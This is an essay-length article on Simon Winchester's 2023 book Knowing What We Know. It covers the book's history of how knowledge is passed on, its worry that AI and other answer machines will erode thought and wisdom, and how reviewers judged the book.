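# Simon Winchester's Knowing What We Know (2023) and its treatment of AI

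## What is Knowing What We Know, and what history does it tell?

*Knowing What We Know* (2023), by the British-American journalist Simon Winchester, is a popular history of how people have gathered, stored and passed on knowledge, from clay tablets to ChatGPT. Winchester worries about what happens to memory, thought and wisdom once machines supply the answers, but he ends with the hope that leaving the remembering to machines might give people more room to think. Most of the book is not about AI, which appears only at the end of the fifth chapter. The first four chapters deal mainly with schools, libraries, printing, broadcasting and propaganda.

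Winchester studied geology at Oxford and worked for a mining company before he turned to newspapers. He covered the Troubles in Northern Ireland for the *Guardian*, and then Washington at the end of the Nixon presidency. His best-known book, *The Professor and the Madman* (1998), is about a retired army surgeon in an English asylum who became one of the most prolific contributors to the Oxford English Dictionary. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) in a suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists him among twelve nonfiction writers who accused the companies of copying books to train language models, AI systems that learn to write replies from large amounts of text. Shelf Awareness' *Rediscover* (2026) reported that he died on 3 November 2026, aged 82.

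Harper released the American edition on 25 April 2023, and Kirkus Reviews (2023) lists it at 464 pages. William Collins published the book in Britain the same month. Winchester's stated aim, quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of *Knowing What We Know* (2023), was "to tell the story of how knowledge has been passed" from its many sources into human minds, and how the means of passing it on have changed over thousands of years. He also wrote the book out of concern for "the problematic future of human wisdom", as Mika Provata-Carlone quotes him in a review for the online magazine Bookanista. He most feared losing wisdom, by which he meant roughly the good judgement that knowledge and reflection can produce.

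### What Winchester meant by knowledge

*Knowing What We Know* opens in London in 1947, when Winchester, not quite three years old, stepped into a rubber boot and a wasp stung him. According to SuperSummary's study guide, he remembered learning in that instant what a wasp was, what it could do, and which of his feet was the left one. *The getting of wisdom* (2023), a review in The Spectator Australia, quotes his line "I had inadvertently acquired a morsel of knowledge."

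After discussing the wasp, Winchester turned to the word "knowledge." Its first recorded use, spelled *cnawlece*, is in the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle for the year 963. He then took up the traditional philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and she has good reason to believe it. This excludes lucky guesses, which lack a good reason, and well-supported beliefs that are false.

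The definition goes back to Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, written around 369 BC. According to SuperSummary, Winchester has Socrates propose it, but in the dialogue Socrates examines and rejects it. The American philosopher Edmund Gettier raised a further objection in a three-page paper in 1963. In one example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. He had good reason for his belief, but it was true only by luck, so most philosophers would deny that he knew it.

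Tinniswood, a former philosophy student who had hoped for more, says in the review *Who Needs Immanuel Kant?* that Gettier gets "barely a passing mention" in the book. This probably matters little for Winchester's purposes. He needed a working definition of knowledge, and the part that matters most in a history is the need for a good reason for belief. He argued that for centuries religious authorities told people what to accept as true, until Enlightenment writers such as Locke, Voltaire and Kant tied belief to evidence that anyone could test. Much of the rest of his history is about who supplies the reasons and whether they can be trusted.

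His other framing idea is the DIKW pyramid, a model from information science in which data yield information, information yields knowledge, and knowledge is the basis of wisdom. Winchester traced the model to *The Rock*, T. S. Eliot's 1934 pageant play. Its chorus asks, "Where is the wisdom we have lost in knowledge?" and then, "Where is the knowledge we have lost in information?" Winchester wrote that this passage "helped to originate" the pyramid. It is also one of the book's epigraphs, as Bookreporter's review notes.

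If so, the information scientists reversed Eliot's idea. Each layer of their pyramid supports the one above it, whereas in the poem wisdom is lost in knowledge and knowledge in information, so people who accumulate information end up with less knowledge than before. Eliot also doesn't mention data, the pyramid's bottom layer. Winchester used the scientists' diagram but shares Eliot's worry about losing knowledge.

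### The six chapters

Reviewers disagree about how the book ends, so the order of the chapters is worth setting down. Schlow Library's catalogue entry for *Knowing what we know* gives a prologue, "To Know This Only, That He Nothing Knew", and then:

1. "Teach Your Children Well", on schools and examinations
2. "Gathering the Harvest", on libraries, museums and encyclopedias
3. "This Just In", on paper, printing, newspapers, photographs and broadcasting
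4. "Annals of Manipulation", on propaganda and public relations
5. "Just Leave the Thinking to Us", on machines that do mental work, up to and including AI
6. "The First and Wisest of Them All", on polymaths and on wisdom

The titles of the prologue and the last chapter are two halves of a sentence from Milton's *Paradise Regained* about Socrates, the wise man who claimed to know only that he knew nothing.

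In Skeptic's *Known Knowns*, Michelle Ainsworth writes that the penultimate chapter covers polymaths and wisdom and that the book concludes with ChatGPT. The catalogue, SuperSummary and The Spectator Australia all contradict her on the order. This may be an innocent mistake, because the last pages of the chapter on wisdom return to the machines, and a reader could easily remember those pages as a separate chapter.

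### Oral tradition and schools

Before discussing schools, Winchester told a story about people who had none. On 26 December 2004, an earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean that killed nearly a quarter of a million people. The Andaman Islands lay a few hundred miles north of the epicentre. About 7,000 people died there, according to SuperSummary. The Spectator Australia reports that almost all of them were settlers whose families had come from the Indian mainland within the last few generations. The 500 or so members of three indigenous groups, the Onge, the Jarawa and the Sentinelese, all survived.

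Winchester's explanation was that their traditions told them to run inland and uphill if the tide ran out too fast, the sand dried unexpectedly or the water changed colour. He meant the case to show that knowledge can last for generations without writing, and can save lives that modern information did not. The case also fits the pyramid fairly well, because a change in the water's colour is only a datum, and they needed an inherited memory of earlier waves to interpret it.

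It is less clear how the warning was passed down through the generations. The Spectator Australia's reviewer guesses that it was through poetry or song. The Sentinelese refuse contact with outsiders, so in their case, at least, the explanation is inferred from their survival.

In Winchester's account, writing began as bookkeeping. His earliest example is a clay tablet from around 3100 BC on which an accountant named Kushim recorded a receipt of barley. Schools followed, and some 4,000 years ago boys at Nippur, in what is now Iraq, were copying lessons onto damp clay in a building that historians call the Tablet House. Winchester compared them with a child in second-century Egypt whose wooden notebook is now in the British Library. The teacher scratched a moral sentence in Greek onto a wax panel and the pupil copied it underneath, much as a scribe at Nippur had made his pupils do two thousand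 years before. The two examples show how little the basic method of teaching changed over that time, and how far it spread. Provata-Carlone thinks Winchester made the connection between the two much too direct.

The first chapter opens in Bangalore. Only SuperSummary gives the details. In 2003 Shukla Bose, a successful businesswoman, set up a trestle table beside a foul canal in one of the city's worst slums and offered free lessons to any child who came. Eleven signed up on the first day. By 2021 she had four schools and a junior college, with 1,600 students.

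Winchester used Bose's schools to argue that curiosity drives people to acquire knowledge, and he borrowed a scheme from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne to specify the kind he meant. Berlyne distinguished specific curiosity, the wish for one missing answer, from diversive curiosity, a restless appetite for anything new. He also distinguished perceptual curiosity, which a strange sight or sound sets off, from epistemic curiosity, a desire for knowledge itself. The Bangalore story is rather thin evidence for Winchester's argument, because parents in a slum have other good reasons to want a free school, and the hope of a better job would fill the classrooms just as effectively.

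The children in Bangalore learn because they want to know, whereas China's gaokao, the national university entrance examination, uses what students know to sort them. Ten million students sit it each June, and Ainsworth describes it as a single test that settles a teenager's job prospects for life. Winchester traces it to the imperial examinations, which began in AD 589, according to SuperSummary. He discusses it alongside British school examinations and the American SAT, whose creator, the Princeton eugenicist Carl Brigham, later repudiated his racially biased methods.

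A third story about education is about Japan catching up with the West. The Japanese scholar Fukuzawa Yukichi sailed to San Francisco in 1860 and came home convinced that his country must absorb Western knowledge or fall under Western rule.

### Storing it all

"Gathering the Harvest" is about how knowledge is stored outside people's heads. Winchester began with King Ashurbanipal's library at Nineveh, from the seventh century BC, and the Great Library that the Ptolemies built at Alexandria four centuries later. He also described libraries that armies destroyed, including Warsaw's collections, which the Nazis razed in 1944, and the university library in Mosul, which ISIS burned. Libraries keep knowledge from being forgotten, but they also gather many books in one place, where a single fire can destroy them. His main example for museums was the rescue of a Chinese collection during political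 turmoil, and Ainsworth notes that Winchester was also interested in how China's government has viewed the treasures since.

Diderot and d'Alembert, who edited the *Encyclopédie* in eighteenth-century France, wanted readers to have a digest of everything in their own homes. Winchester, who loved encyclopedias as a boy, traces their history from there through the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose last printed edition came out in 2010, to Wikipedia, which took over their role.

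The oddest of these projects is the Mundaneum. In 1895 two Belgians, Paul Otlet and Henri La Fontaine, set out to catalogue all human knowledge on index cards. In the NZ Herald's retelling, each card held a piece of information and was kept in a specially made cabinet, and staff used an elaborate index to find it. The index used the Universal Decimal Classification, which gives every subject its own number. A member of the public could telephone with a question and pay 27 Belgian francs for the answer.

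Otlet and La Fontaine's collection grew to fill 150 rooms and became more than they could manage. Each new card made it more complete but slower to search, a problem they could not solve with paper and filing cabinets. They were more or less right about what people would want, but they needed a machine that could look things up, and nobody had one for most of the next century.

### Paper, print and the BBC

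The third chapter goes back to the history of paper and printing. Cai Lun, an official at the Chinese court, is traditionally credited with inventing paper in AD 105, and according to legend he got the idea from watching wasps build their nests. In the 1440s Johannes Gutenberg began casting movable metal type at Mainz, and he printed his Bible between 1452 and 1455. Winchester stressed that Gutenberg chose the Bible because it would sell. Gutenberg was not the first to print this way. Bookanista notes that Korean printers used movable type in 1377 to produce the *Jikji*, a collection of Buddhist teachings.

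Cheap printing made it possible to educate adults who had little schooling. Reformers founded the Society for the Diffusion of Useful Knowledge in London in 1826. It sold slim, inexpensive booklets on secular subjects, and later a *Penny Magazine*. Its main series was Lord Brougham's *Library of Useful Knowledge*. Winchester called this the "horizontal transmission of knowledge", meaning that knowledge passed between people living at the same time instead of from parents to children.

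It also started an argument. Supporters spoke of the March of Mind and held that everyone had a right to know everything, while opponents warned that educated workers would riot. The argument matters to the book's larger question because it was about whether ordinary people should have easy access to knowledge. Winchester sided with the reformers, but he later worried that access might become so easy that nobody would bother to learn.

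Winchester then turned to news, following newspapers from a sheet printed in Strasbourg at the start of the seventeenth century. He used the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, the subject of one of his earlier books, to show how the telegraph let people on the far side of the world read about a disaster soon after it happened. To show what photographs added that print could not, he wrote about William Anders's 1968 picture of the Earth rising over the Moon and the images from Vietnam that turned many Americans against the war.

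Winchester's model for broadcasting was the BBC under John Reith, who became its first director-general in 1927 and held that it should inform, educate and entertain. Winchester called it the "gold standard" of public broadcasting, and Ainsworth says he chose it because radio news around the world copied its style. The NZ Herald's reviewer remarks more drily that the BBC spread the right kind of knowledge "as decreed by BBC management". The criticism is fair. Reith's BBC could educate millions at once because a few people decided what they would hear, and a less scrupulous management could have used the same transmitters for other purposes.

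### Propaganda

In the fourth chapter, Winchester wrote that skilful distortion can be worse than an outright lie because it is harder to correct, and that "the principal villain is propaganda", in a passage the California Review of Books quotes in its review. One of his commercial examples is Edward Bernays, a nephew of Sigmund Freud and a founder of public relations, who persuaded women to smoke by calling cigarettes "torches of freedom". A political example is the Zinoviev letter of 1924, a forgery leaked to the *Daily Mail* shortly before a general election. Winchester held that the letter helped to bring down Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government, though Labour's total vote rose at that election.

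The chapter relies mainly on two longer cases. The first is the massacre of 4 June 1989 around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, which the Chinese government has since removed from public memory inside China. Winchester describes talking to a Chinese student who had never heard of it, an encounter that Gluf, in *Book Review*, singles out as one of the book's most telling. Leaving the event out of everything the student was likely to read was enough to keep the student from knowing about it, without any need for a false account.

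The second case comes from Winchester's own reporting. He was in Derry for the *Guardian* on 30 January 1972, Bloody Sunday, when British paratroopers shot dead thirteen unarmed civilians. The paper printed his report from the scene the next morning. The army blamed the victims, and an official tribunal largely cleared the soldiers. Winchester testified against the army's version, which the Saville Inquiry overturned in 2010.

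## What does the book say AI will do to human thought?

In the fifth chapter of *Knowing What We Know*, Winchester fears that machines that let people use knowledge without learning it will leave them less wise, though he mostly poses this as a question. In the first four chapters, people store, spread and sometimes falsify knowledge, but anyone who wants to use it still has to learn it first.

### From the calculator to Wikipedia

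Most of the machines in the chapter are not AI. According to the NZ Herald's list, the pocket calculator spared millions of people from needing to know basic maths, GPS spared navigators from using the sextant, and search engines and Wikipedia spared many people from needing to know much. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using a tool or a record to do mental work such as remembering, calculating or finding the way.

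These devices differ in how much they leave to the user. Someone with a calculator still has to know which sum to do. Early spell-checkers left quite a lot to the writer, as shown by a comic verse, reproduced by Bookanista, that begins "Eye have a spelling chequer". A simple spell-checker compares each word with a list, and it accepts that line because every word in it is on the list. The writer no longer has to remember how to spell "chequer" but still has to know that it's the wrong word.

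GPS leaves much less. Winchester gives some of the credit for it to William Guier and George Weiffenbach, two American physicists named in *The Eye of Desire and the Pilot of the Soul*, a Hong Kong review of the book. In 1957 they worked out the orbit of Sputnik, the first satellite, from the way the pitch of its radio signal changed as it passed over them. A colleague then realized that if you already knew a satellite's orbit, you could use the same signal to work out where you were.

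Winchester illustrates what people had to do before GPS with a story about being in a small boat that had to find its way to land without it. Skeptic describes him stumbling through the complex skills this took. The traditional method uses a sextant, which measures angles, along with a clock and a book of tables.

Around midday the navigator measures the sun's angle above the horizon until it stops climbing. Suppose the highest reading is 65 degrees. The sun is then 25 degrees from directly overhead. Tables give the latitude where the sun is directly overhead that day, say 15 degrees north. If the sun is due south of the boat, the boat must be 25 degrees north of that latitude, at 40 degrees north.

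The navigator needs an accurate clock to find his longitude. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so if the sun reaches its highest point three hours later than it did at Greenwich, the boat is 45 degrees west. If the clock is wrong by one minute, it puts the longitude off by a quarter of a degree, which at this latitude is more than 11 nautical miles. The navigator also has to correct for his height above the water and for the bending of light in the atmosphere, all on a moving deck. If clouds hide the sun, he estimates his position from the boat's speed, its heading and the time since he last knew where he was.

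A GPS receiver replaces the whole procedure with a dot on a map. The sailor no longer needs the tables, the arithmetic or any idea of why the method works. He is almost certainly safer, as Winchester's own stumbling suggests. But someone who has never learned the method can't fall back on it when the receiver fails, and is less likely to notice when the dot is in the wrong place.

Wikipedia removes the need to remember facts, but Winchester found that it can get them wrong. Late in his research, he read there that a pioneer of internet technology had died. The next morning he learned from social media that the pioneer was alive. In the terms he sets out in the book's first pages, he had held a well-supported belief that wasn't knowledge. The correction came far faster than it could have in a printed encyclopedia, but it still depended on somebody knowing that the pioneer was alive.

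### McCarthy, GPT-2 and "Ozymandias"

Winchester's history of AI goes back to John McCarthy, the American computer scientist usually called its founder. Bookanista says, without naming him, that he was the son of ardent communists, grew up reading Soviet science books and later became an ardent Republican. McCarthy and three colleagues used the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

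For decades many researchers tried to do this by writing down rules. A language model learns from text instead. During training it repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage that a person wrote, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the right word more likely next time. After enough training, the model can write by predicting one word, adding it to the text, and predicting again. *GPT-2 and You* (Cohen, 2019) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-2, its 2019 model, "generates coherent paragraphs of text".

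This makes a language model a different kind of device from the others in the chapter. A search engine finds a page somebody has written, and the reader has to judge it and combine it with others. A language model composes the answer itself, so it can take over some of the judging and combining.

Winchester asked GPT-2 to rewrite the ending of "Ozymandias", Shelley's sonnet about the ruined statue of a boastful king. Dennis Duncan, reviewing the book for The Spectator Australia, reports that the result was free verse, with neither rhyme nor iambic pentameter. In the copy Duncan received early in 2023, Winchester guessed that "these bugs may be worked out in GPT-3".

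That guess was already out of date, because OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020. The company had also released ChatGPT in November 2022. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says ChatGPT can hold a conversation, solve maths problems and write essays and poetry. The finished book, which reached Duncan in April, has an extra paragraph. In it Winchester called GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, "game-changing", and said it could write limericks, funny jokes, and dissertations in the style of the Bible or Harry Potter. He expected more such "GPT magic" to appear before publication, and GPT-4 came out in March.

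Winchester's direct evidence about language models was one poem from an old system and a paragraph about a newer one. His argument doesn't depend much on either, since he based it on calculators, GPS and Wikipedia. He had little time to consider whether a machine that composes answers changes the argument.

### The argument in four steps

Winchester stated his worry in a sentence that Michael Dirda (2023), in *Simon Winchester considers the fate of humankind when machines think for us*, quotes from the book. He feared that an "all-too-readily available stockpile of information" would reduce the need to retain knowledge, then make people less thoughtful, and so make wisdom less common. Laid out in order, the argument is:

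1. Machines supply facts and answers on demand.
2. People therefore retain less.
3. With less retained, they think less.
4. With less thought, wisdom becomes rarer.

Winchester argued for the first step at length, and the history of the devices is good evidence for it. He also argued for part of the second. The sextant shows that people can stop needing a skill, and most people probably won't learn a skill they don't need. But people remember plenty of things they don't need, such as song lyrics and football scores, so having less need to retain knowledge doesn't necessarily mean retaining less of it. Winchester was careful about this distinction in a passage that Bookreporter quotes, where he asked what would happen to society when there was "no absolute need to know or retain" anything, and stressed the word "retain".

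Winchester only asked questions about the third and fourth steps. He recalled Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where, he wrote, people fall in love with devices that help them not to think. (This is closer to the critic Neil Postman's summary of Huxley than to the novel, in which the state relies mainly on conditioning and a drug.) Winchester thought the prediction was coming true. He then asked whether people might become less thoughtful and, if they did, what the prospects would be for wisdom. He came closest to asserting a conclusion in Bookanista's extracts, where he wrote that "humanity's very mental existence must be considered to be at risk", but this claims only a risk, and more questions follow it.

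The third step, from remembering less to thinking less, most needs an argument. One possible reason for it is that people think with what they already know. The book's pages on Chinese schooling contain an example, which Dirda retells. In a 2018 test, 11-year-olds had to say how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats. One answer was that the captain must be at least 28, because the animals would weigh at least 7,700 kilograms, anyone piloting a boat with more than 5,000 kilograms of cargo must have held a licence for five years, and nobody can get the licence before the age of 23.

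Finding that answer took someone who knew, or at least suspected, that there were rules about cargo and licences. Looking up the captain's age would not have been enough. Dirda credits the answer to a child, which would support Winchester well. But news reports at the time credited it to a user of the Chinese social network Weibo, who could have looked up every number in it. If the reports are right, the example supports a weaker version of the third step, in which a person needs to remember enough to know what to look for and can leave many of the details to a machine.

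### Not a fear of rogue machines

Bookanista reads Winchester as less concerned that AI would replace or eradicate people than that they would hand over so much mental work that their own minds decayed. Winchester does touch on a common warning about AI, that people could lose control of a system whose goals they don't share. Bookreporter quotes his suggestion that a computer might one day be "fully sentient", with concerns "that may not be wholly consonant with our own". But this is a side remark, and his main argument doesn't depend on it.

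The two fears call for different remedies. Winchester's fear could come true even if every machine did what its makers intended and never gave a wrong answer. Reliable machines would make it worse, because an error like the one on Wikipedia gives people a reason to keep checking. People would give up the sextant, and later perhaps the essay, without being forced, because the alternative was easier.

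Winchester also worried about what purpose people would have. Kirkus Reviews quotes him asking, if machines acquire our knowledge and do our thinking, "what, pray, is the need for us to be?" This is separate from the question of whether minds will decay, since a person could stay sharp and still see no point in knowing anything.

### Polymaths, a panel and two philosophers

The last chapter turns from machines to people Winchester admired for how much they knew. One is Benjamin Jowett, the Victorian classicist who ran Balliol College, Oxford, and who claims in a student rhyme that "what I don't know isn't knowledge." Others include Shen Gua, an eleventh-century Chinese scientist; Africanus Horton, a nineteenth-century West African doctor; and the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and Frank Ramsey, who both died young.

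Winchester uses the atomic bomb to show that knowing a great deal does not make someone wise. According to Skeptic, his discussion of wisdom centres on whether it was wise to drop the bombs on Japan in 1945. The physicists who built them were as knowledgeable and thoughtful as any group in history, yet people still disagree about the answer. This complicates the fourth step of his argument, because it suggests that thought, even if necessary for wisdom, isn't enough.

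Winchester reported the views on wisdom of a panel of thirty experts, which Bookanista connects with a London centre for "evidence-based wisdom". The findings match those of a 2010 survey led by the psychiatrist Dilip Jeste at the University of California, San Diego. The experts thought wisdom was a rare state, partly cognitive and partly emotional. They thought researchers could measure it, people could learn it, and it increased with age, but no pill would produce it. They distinguished it from both intelligence and spirituality, although they thought a person who lacked both was unlikely to be wise.

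If the panel was right, people get some of their wisdom from living a long time and paying attention, which a search engine doesn't prevent. That would have been a useful reply to the fear in the previous chapter. But according to Bookanista, Winchester set the panel's definition aside and turned to Aristotle and Confucius. "Confucius laid down rules; Aristotle opened doors," he wrote. He credited Confucius with the idea of a way to right behaviour, and Aristotle with showing how a virtuous life leads to *eudaimonia*, which he translated as "happiness", though many scholars prefer "flourishing". On this view, wisdom is mostly about how to live and requires some knowledge, but not a vast amount.

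### The freed-mind hope

This leads to the book's ending. In a passage that Bookreporter quotes, Winchester asks whether no longer needing to do arithmetic, learn geography, spell or memorise facts "actually frees parts of the mind". If machines store and retrieve the facts, people might have the room and leisure to "suppose, ponder, ruminate, consider, assess, wonder, contemplate, imagine, dream". They might then become thoughtful, considerate, patient and wise.

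Like the fear, this hope of a freed mind starts with machines supplying the answers and people retaining less. In the hopeful version, though, retaining less is a relief rather than a loss, because the facts were taking up room. People then think more, and since thought leads to wisdom in both versions, they also become wiser.

Winchester gives few grounds for this "what if", and much of the rest of the book is evidence against it. His polymaths drew on the many facts they knew. The Andaman islanders survived the tsunami because they remembered what a retreating sea meant when they had no time to look it up. Dirda points out that Sherlock Holmes had a similar theory in *A Study in Scarlet*, where he compares the brain to an attic with limited space. But Holmes left out astronomy to make room for the facts he needed as a detective, about poisons, soils and the history of crime.

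The book's history contains a better argument for the hope. Writing and then print had already taken over much of the work of remembering. As Skeptic notes, people in Gutenberg's time predicted that mass-produced books would weaken memory, and they were right. Yet the Enlightenment, which Winchester admired, came in the centuries after Gutenberg, so at least once people came to remember less without thinking less. Winchester did not develop the parallel, and it is limited because a printed book holds facts and arguments but can't write a reader's essay for her. If a machine considers and assesses as well as remembers, it takes over some of the activities that remembering less was supposed to make room for.

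### What he said afterwards

Publicity for the book mostly left out its hope. RNZ's *From ancient times to AI* (2023), the page for an interview Winchester gave New Zealand's public broadcaster in May 2023, asks whether people are risking their ability to think. Later that month he discussed ChatGPT and GPT-4, among other things, with Michael Shermer on Skeptic's podcast episode *Are We Risking Our Ability to Think?* Professor Buzzkill's page *Transmission of Knowledge* (2023) shares whole phrases with that episode's description. The wording probably came from the publisher, so it is weak evidence of what Winchester thought.

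Winchester was more revealing in a talk that November at the Providence Athenaeum, a library in Rhode Island. He wondered aloud whether people now have so much information that it gets in the way of thinking, according to *Enjoying a Feast of Knowledge With an Extraordinary Writer* (King, 2023). He suggested that perhaps Aristotle, Plato and Euclid did so well because there was so little to know and no earlier thinkers to constrain them.

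This comes close to supplying the missing argument for the hope that machines will free the mind. If people think badly when their heads are crowded, moving some of what they know to a machine should help. The argument isn't very convincing about Aristotle, who began his *Metaphysics* by reviewing earlier philosophers' theories and whose school is said to have collected the constitutions of 158 states. In the same talk, Winchester also remarked that people are losing their sense of direction, which returns to his fear about what machines will do to human thought. King adds that he certainly didn't want anyone to become a know-nothing.

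Winchester's part in the lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft doesn't show whether he thinks language models make their users less thoughtful, because he could object to the copying of books either way.

Winchester probably never settled what AI will do to human thought. A reader's blog post, *Books I'm reading* (2025), complains that he doesn't answer whether easy access to knowledge is a loss or frees the mind for other things, and the Providence talk also supports both views. If he leaned either way, it was towards the worry that it is a loss. He spent a chapter on that worry and illustrated it from his own life, but gave the more hopeful view only a few sentences and no example of anyone whom a machine had made wiser.

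## How did reviewers judge the book and its pages on AI?

Most reviewers enjoyed *Knowing What We Know*, though several of them doubted that it had a thesis. Reviewers had less to say about its pages on language models. Dennis Duncan examined those pages most closely, but many others had a view on whether Winchester's fear and hope were each reasonable.

### Whether there is an argument

Duncan complained in The Spectator Australia that Winchester told stories instead of building a case. Each of the six chapters has a dozen or so numbered sections that "read like standalone pieces", such as a few pages on the *Britannica*, a tribute to the London Library, the plot of Evelyn Waugh's novel *Scoop* and an account of how Winchester got into Oxford. Duncan liked the individual sections but found "almost no connective tissue" between them. He finished the book knowing a little more but "none the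 wiser". He also knew many of the stories already, because Judith Flanders had recently written about alphabetical order, Simon Garfield about encyclopedias and Richard Ovenden about the burning of libraries.

In *Skeptic*, Michelle Ainsworth did see a sequence in the book, from acquiring information to displaying it, then using it, and finally to wisdom. But she noticed it only halfway through, and thought Winchester could have fixed this with a few words near the start. Alyssa Gluf, writing in the *George Washington Journal of Ethics in Publishing*, had similar trouble with the first half, which includes a long list of newspaper names. She found the second half more engrossing, once Winchester turned to the ethics of how people frame what they pass on. By page 46, the Hong Kong reviewer in *The Eye of Desire and the Pilot of the Soul* was wishing they were reading Bill Bryson instead. The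 account of the Bangalore school redeemed the book for this reviewer, who still concluded that it "lacks a strong central thesis".

Adrian Tinniswood was warmer. He had expected a difficult book on the theory of knowledge and was delighted to get "a rich and pensive exploration" of how ideas travel. Peter Sagal, an American radio host, reviewed the book for the New York Times. My Five Things' *Simon Winchester's latest, Knowing What We Know, releases today* (2023), a promotional page on a site that offers online classes, including one by Winchester, quotes the review's opening and closing lines. Sagal conceded that the book might not "propound a new argument for the value of acquiring knowledge", but added that, like all of Winchester's books, it was itself one. Though he phrases it as a graceful compliment, Sagal accepts most of Duncan's point.

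Ainsworth seems right that the chapters have an order, and Duncan right that an order isn't an argument. Winchester's fear about machines would be just as well supported without the Mundaneum or the BBC, because he based it on calculators, GPS and Wikipedia. This doesn't matter to readers who came for the stories, but it hurts the pages on AI. The history of writing and print is some of the best evidence available on what happens when people store knowledge outside their heads, and Winchester had already told most of it without using it to support his fear.

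### Whether a printed book can keep up

Duncan was unusually well placed to judge this because he compared his advance copy with the finished hardback. GPT-4 was already out when he read Winchester's late paragraph on GPT-3.5. He gave no source for his claim that the new model was ten times more powerful, but he was right that the passage was already out of date. He didn't blame Winchester, since editing, printing and distributing a book take months, and he compared writing one about AI to "chasing after an accelerating car".

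The NZ Herald's reviewer credited Winchester with "being up with the play", and the Hong Kong reviewer thought the book deserved a wide audience partly because it was so timely. These verdicts are compatible with Duncan's, because the two reviewers had the subject in mind, which ChatGPT had made more pressing. Duncan was checking what Winchester wrote about particular models, which was out of date within weeks. Ainsworth reviewed the book in October 2024, eighteen months after it came out, and still found its discussion of language models thoughtful.

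In a late update, Winchester could report in a paragraph that a model writes dissertations, but he would have had to rework the chapter to deal with students who stop writing their own.

### Whether the ending persuades

Reviewers disagreed about how hopeful the book is. Harvey Freedenberg, at Bookreporter, thought Winchester's fears "justifiable" and his ending optimistic. Ainsworth took the conclusion to be a fear that technology can hurt people's ability to think for themselves. The reviewer in The Spectator's *In praise of encyclopedias* (2023) found Winchester "haunted by fears" and preferred Garfield's book on encyclopedias as "the more consoling view". Winchester gave his hope so little space that a reader could easily remember only the worry.

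In the Washington Post, Michael Dirda objected to the hope by comparing it to Sherlock Holmes's theory that memory is like an attic. The comparison is unflattering because Holmes uses the theory to excuse not knowing that the Earth goes round the Sun. But Holmes is fictional, so the comparison doesn't show whether memory works that way.

Conan Doyle's later stories support the case better. In *The Valley of Fear*, Holmes lectures a police inspector on breadth of view and the indirect uses of knowledge. In "The Adventure of the Lion's Mane", he describes his mind as a crowded box-room, and he explains a death on a Sussex beach because he dimly remembers reading about a jellyfish. He has to search a garret full of books to find the passage with the details, but without that memory he wouldn't have known to look.

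This objection is a real problem for the hope, but more so for some kinds of mental work than others. Winchester's list of tedious matters included arithmetic, spelling and geography. Long division is a procedure, and someone who hands it to a calculator still knows what division is for. But someone who doesn't know where the Andaman Islands are won't think to ask whether an earthquake off Sumatra threatens them. The objection is therefore much stronger against handing over facts wholesale than against handing over drudgery.

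Gluf and Mika Provata-Carlone approved of the ending, but neither defended the claim that machines would free the mind. Gluf called it "fitting, satisfying" because it left readers examining their own thoughts, though it might have done so equally well if Winchester had stopped at the fear. Provata-Carlone, in Bookanista, found "a plea for hope" in the ending, but a different kind of hope. She based this on Winchester's mention of Kipling's story *The Elephant's Child*, whose hero's curiosity nearly gets him killed. In her reading, wisdom means knowing when to stop wanting merely to know, and people should harness AI "for the needs but not the meaning of life".

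That hope depends on people's restraint, not on spare room in their heads, so Dirda's point about the attic doesn't apply to it. But the hope may be more hers than Winchester's, since she admits that he never directly asks what AI ought to do, and Kipling's story is an odd choice for an argument for restraint. The elephant gets his trunk from the adventure and is much better off with it. When the python remarks that some people do not know what is good for them, he means that the elephant should be glad of the trunk.

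Walter Cummins, in the California Review of Books, had doubts about wisdom itself. He asked whether Aristotle, Winchester's ideal human being, could make sense of the world's problems if he were alive today and knew everything people had learned since. Cummins left the question open. If Aristotle could not, more time to think would not be enough even for the best thinkers.

### Whether the fear is an old one

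The NZ Herald's reviewer imagined an early Mesopotamian curmudgeon watching someone press the first symbols into mud and asking who would bother to remember anything now. Ainsworth thought Winchester should have made more of the similar complaint about print. Cummins wrote that Winchester "echoes Plato's fear of writing".

He was referring to a passage near the end of Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC. Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who brings his inventions, including letters, to King Thamus for approval. In Harold Fowler's translation, on the classics site Perseus, Theuth calls letters "an elixir of memory and wisdom". The Greek word for elixir, *pharmakon*, can also mean a poison. Thamus replies that the inventor of an art is not the right person to judge its effects. He says letters will "produce forgetfulness" because people who trust in marks outside themselves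 will stop practising their memory.

Thamus's second complaint is that pupils will read a great deal without being taught, so they will seem to know many things while remaining mostly ignorant, and they will be tiresome company. Socrates adds a third complaint in his own voice, that written words are like figures in a painting, which look alive but don't answer questions. A reader who doesn't understand a sentence can only reread it, whereas a teacher can explain it, defend it and suit it to the listener.

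Thamus's two complaints about writing closely resemble Winchester's argument about machines. The obvious reply is that people have had such worries for more than two thousand years and civilisation has survived. We can also cite Thamus's complaints today only because Plato wrote them down.

Thamus was probably right about memory, as were the critics of print whom Ainsworth mentions, although nobody measured how much Greeks could remember before and after they learned to read. They were wrong to assume that wisdom would decline too. Writing let people do things they couldn't do in their heads, such as checking a long proof line by line or comparing two accounts of the same battle, and this made up for a good deal of forgetting. So the history is evidence against the idea that people who remember less must think less. But it doesn't show that every later device will bring a similar compensation,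 and writing and print are only two examples to generalise from.

Language models also compose text, whereas books only store it. This weakens Socrates' third complaint, because a reader can question a chatbot, ask it for a simpler explanation or demand objections to what it has just written. That makes it closer than any book to the live teacher Socrates preferred, though it may give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. But Thamus's point about the appearance of wisdom becomes more serious. A student with a language model can hand in a good essay without finding out what she hasn't understood, something she would usually have discovered while writing it herself with the help of a library.

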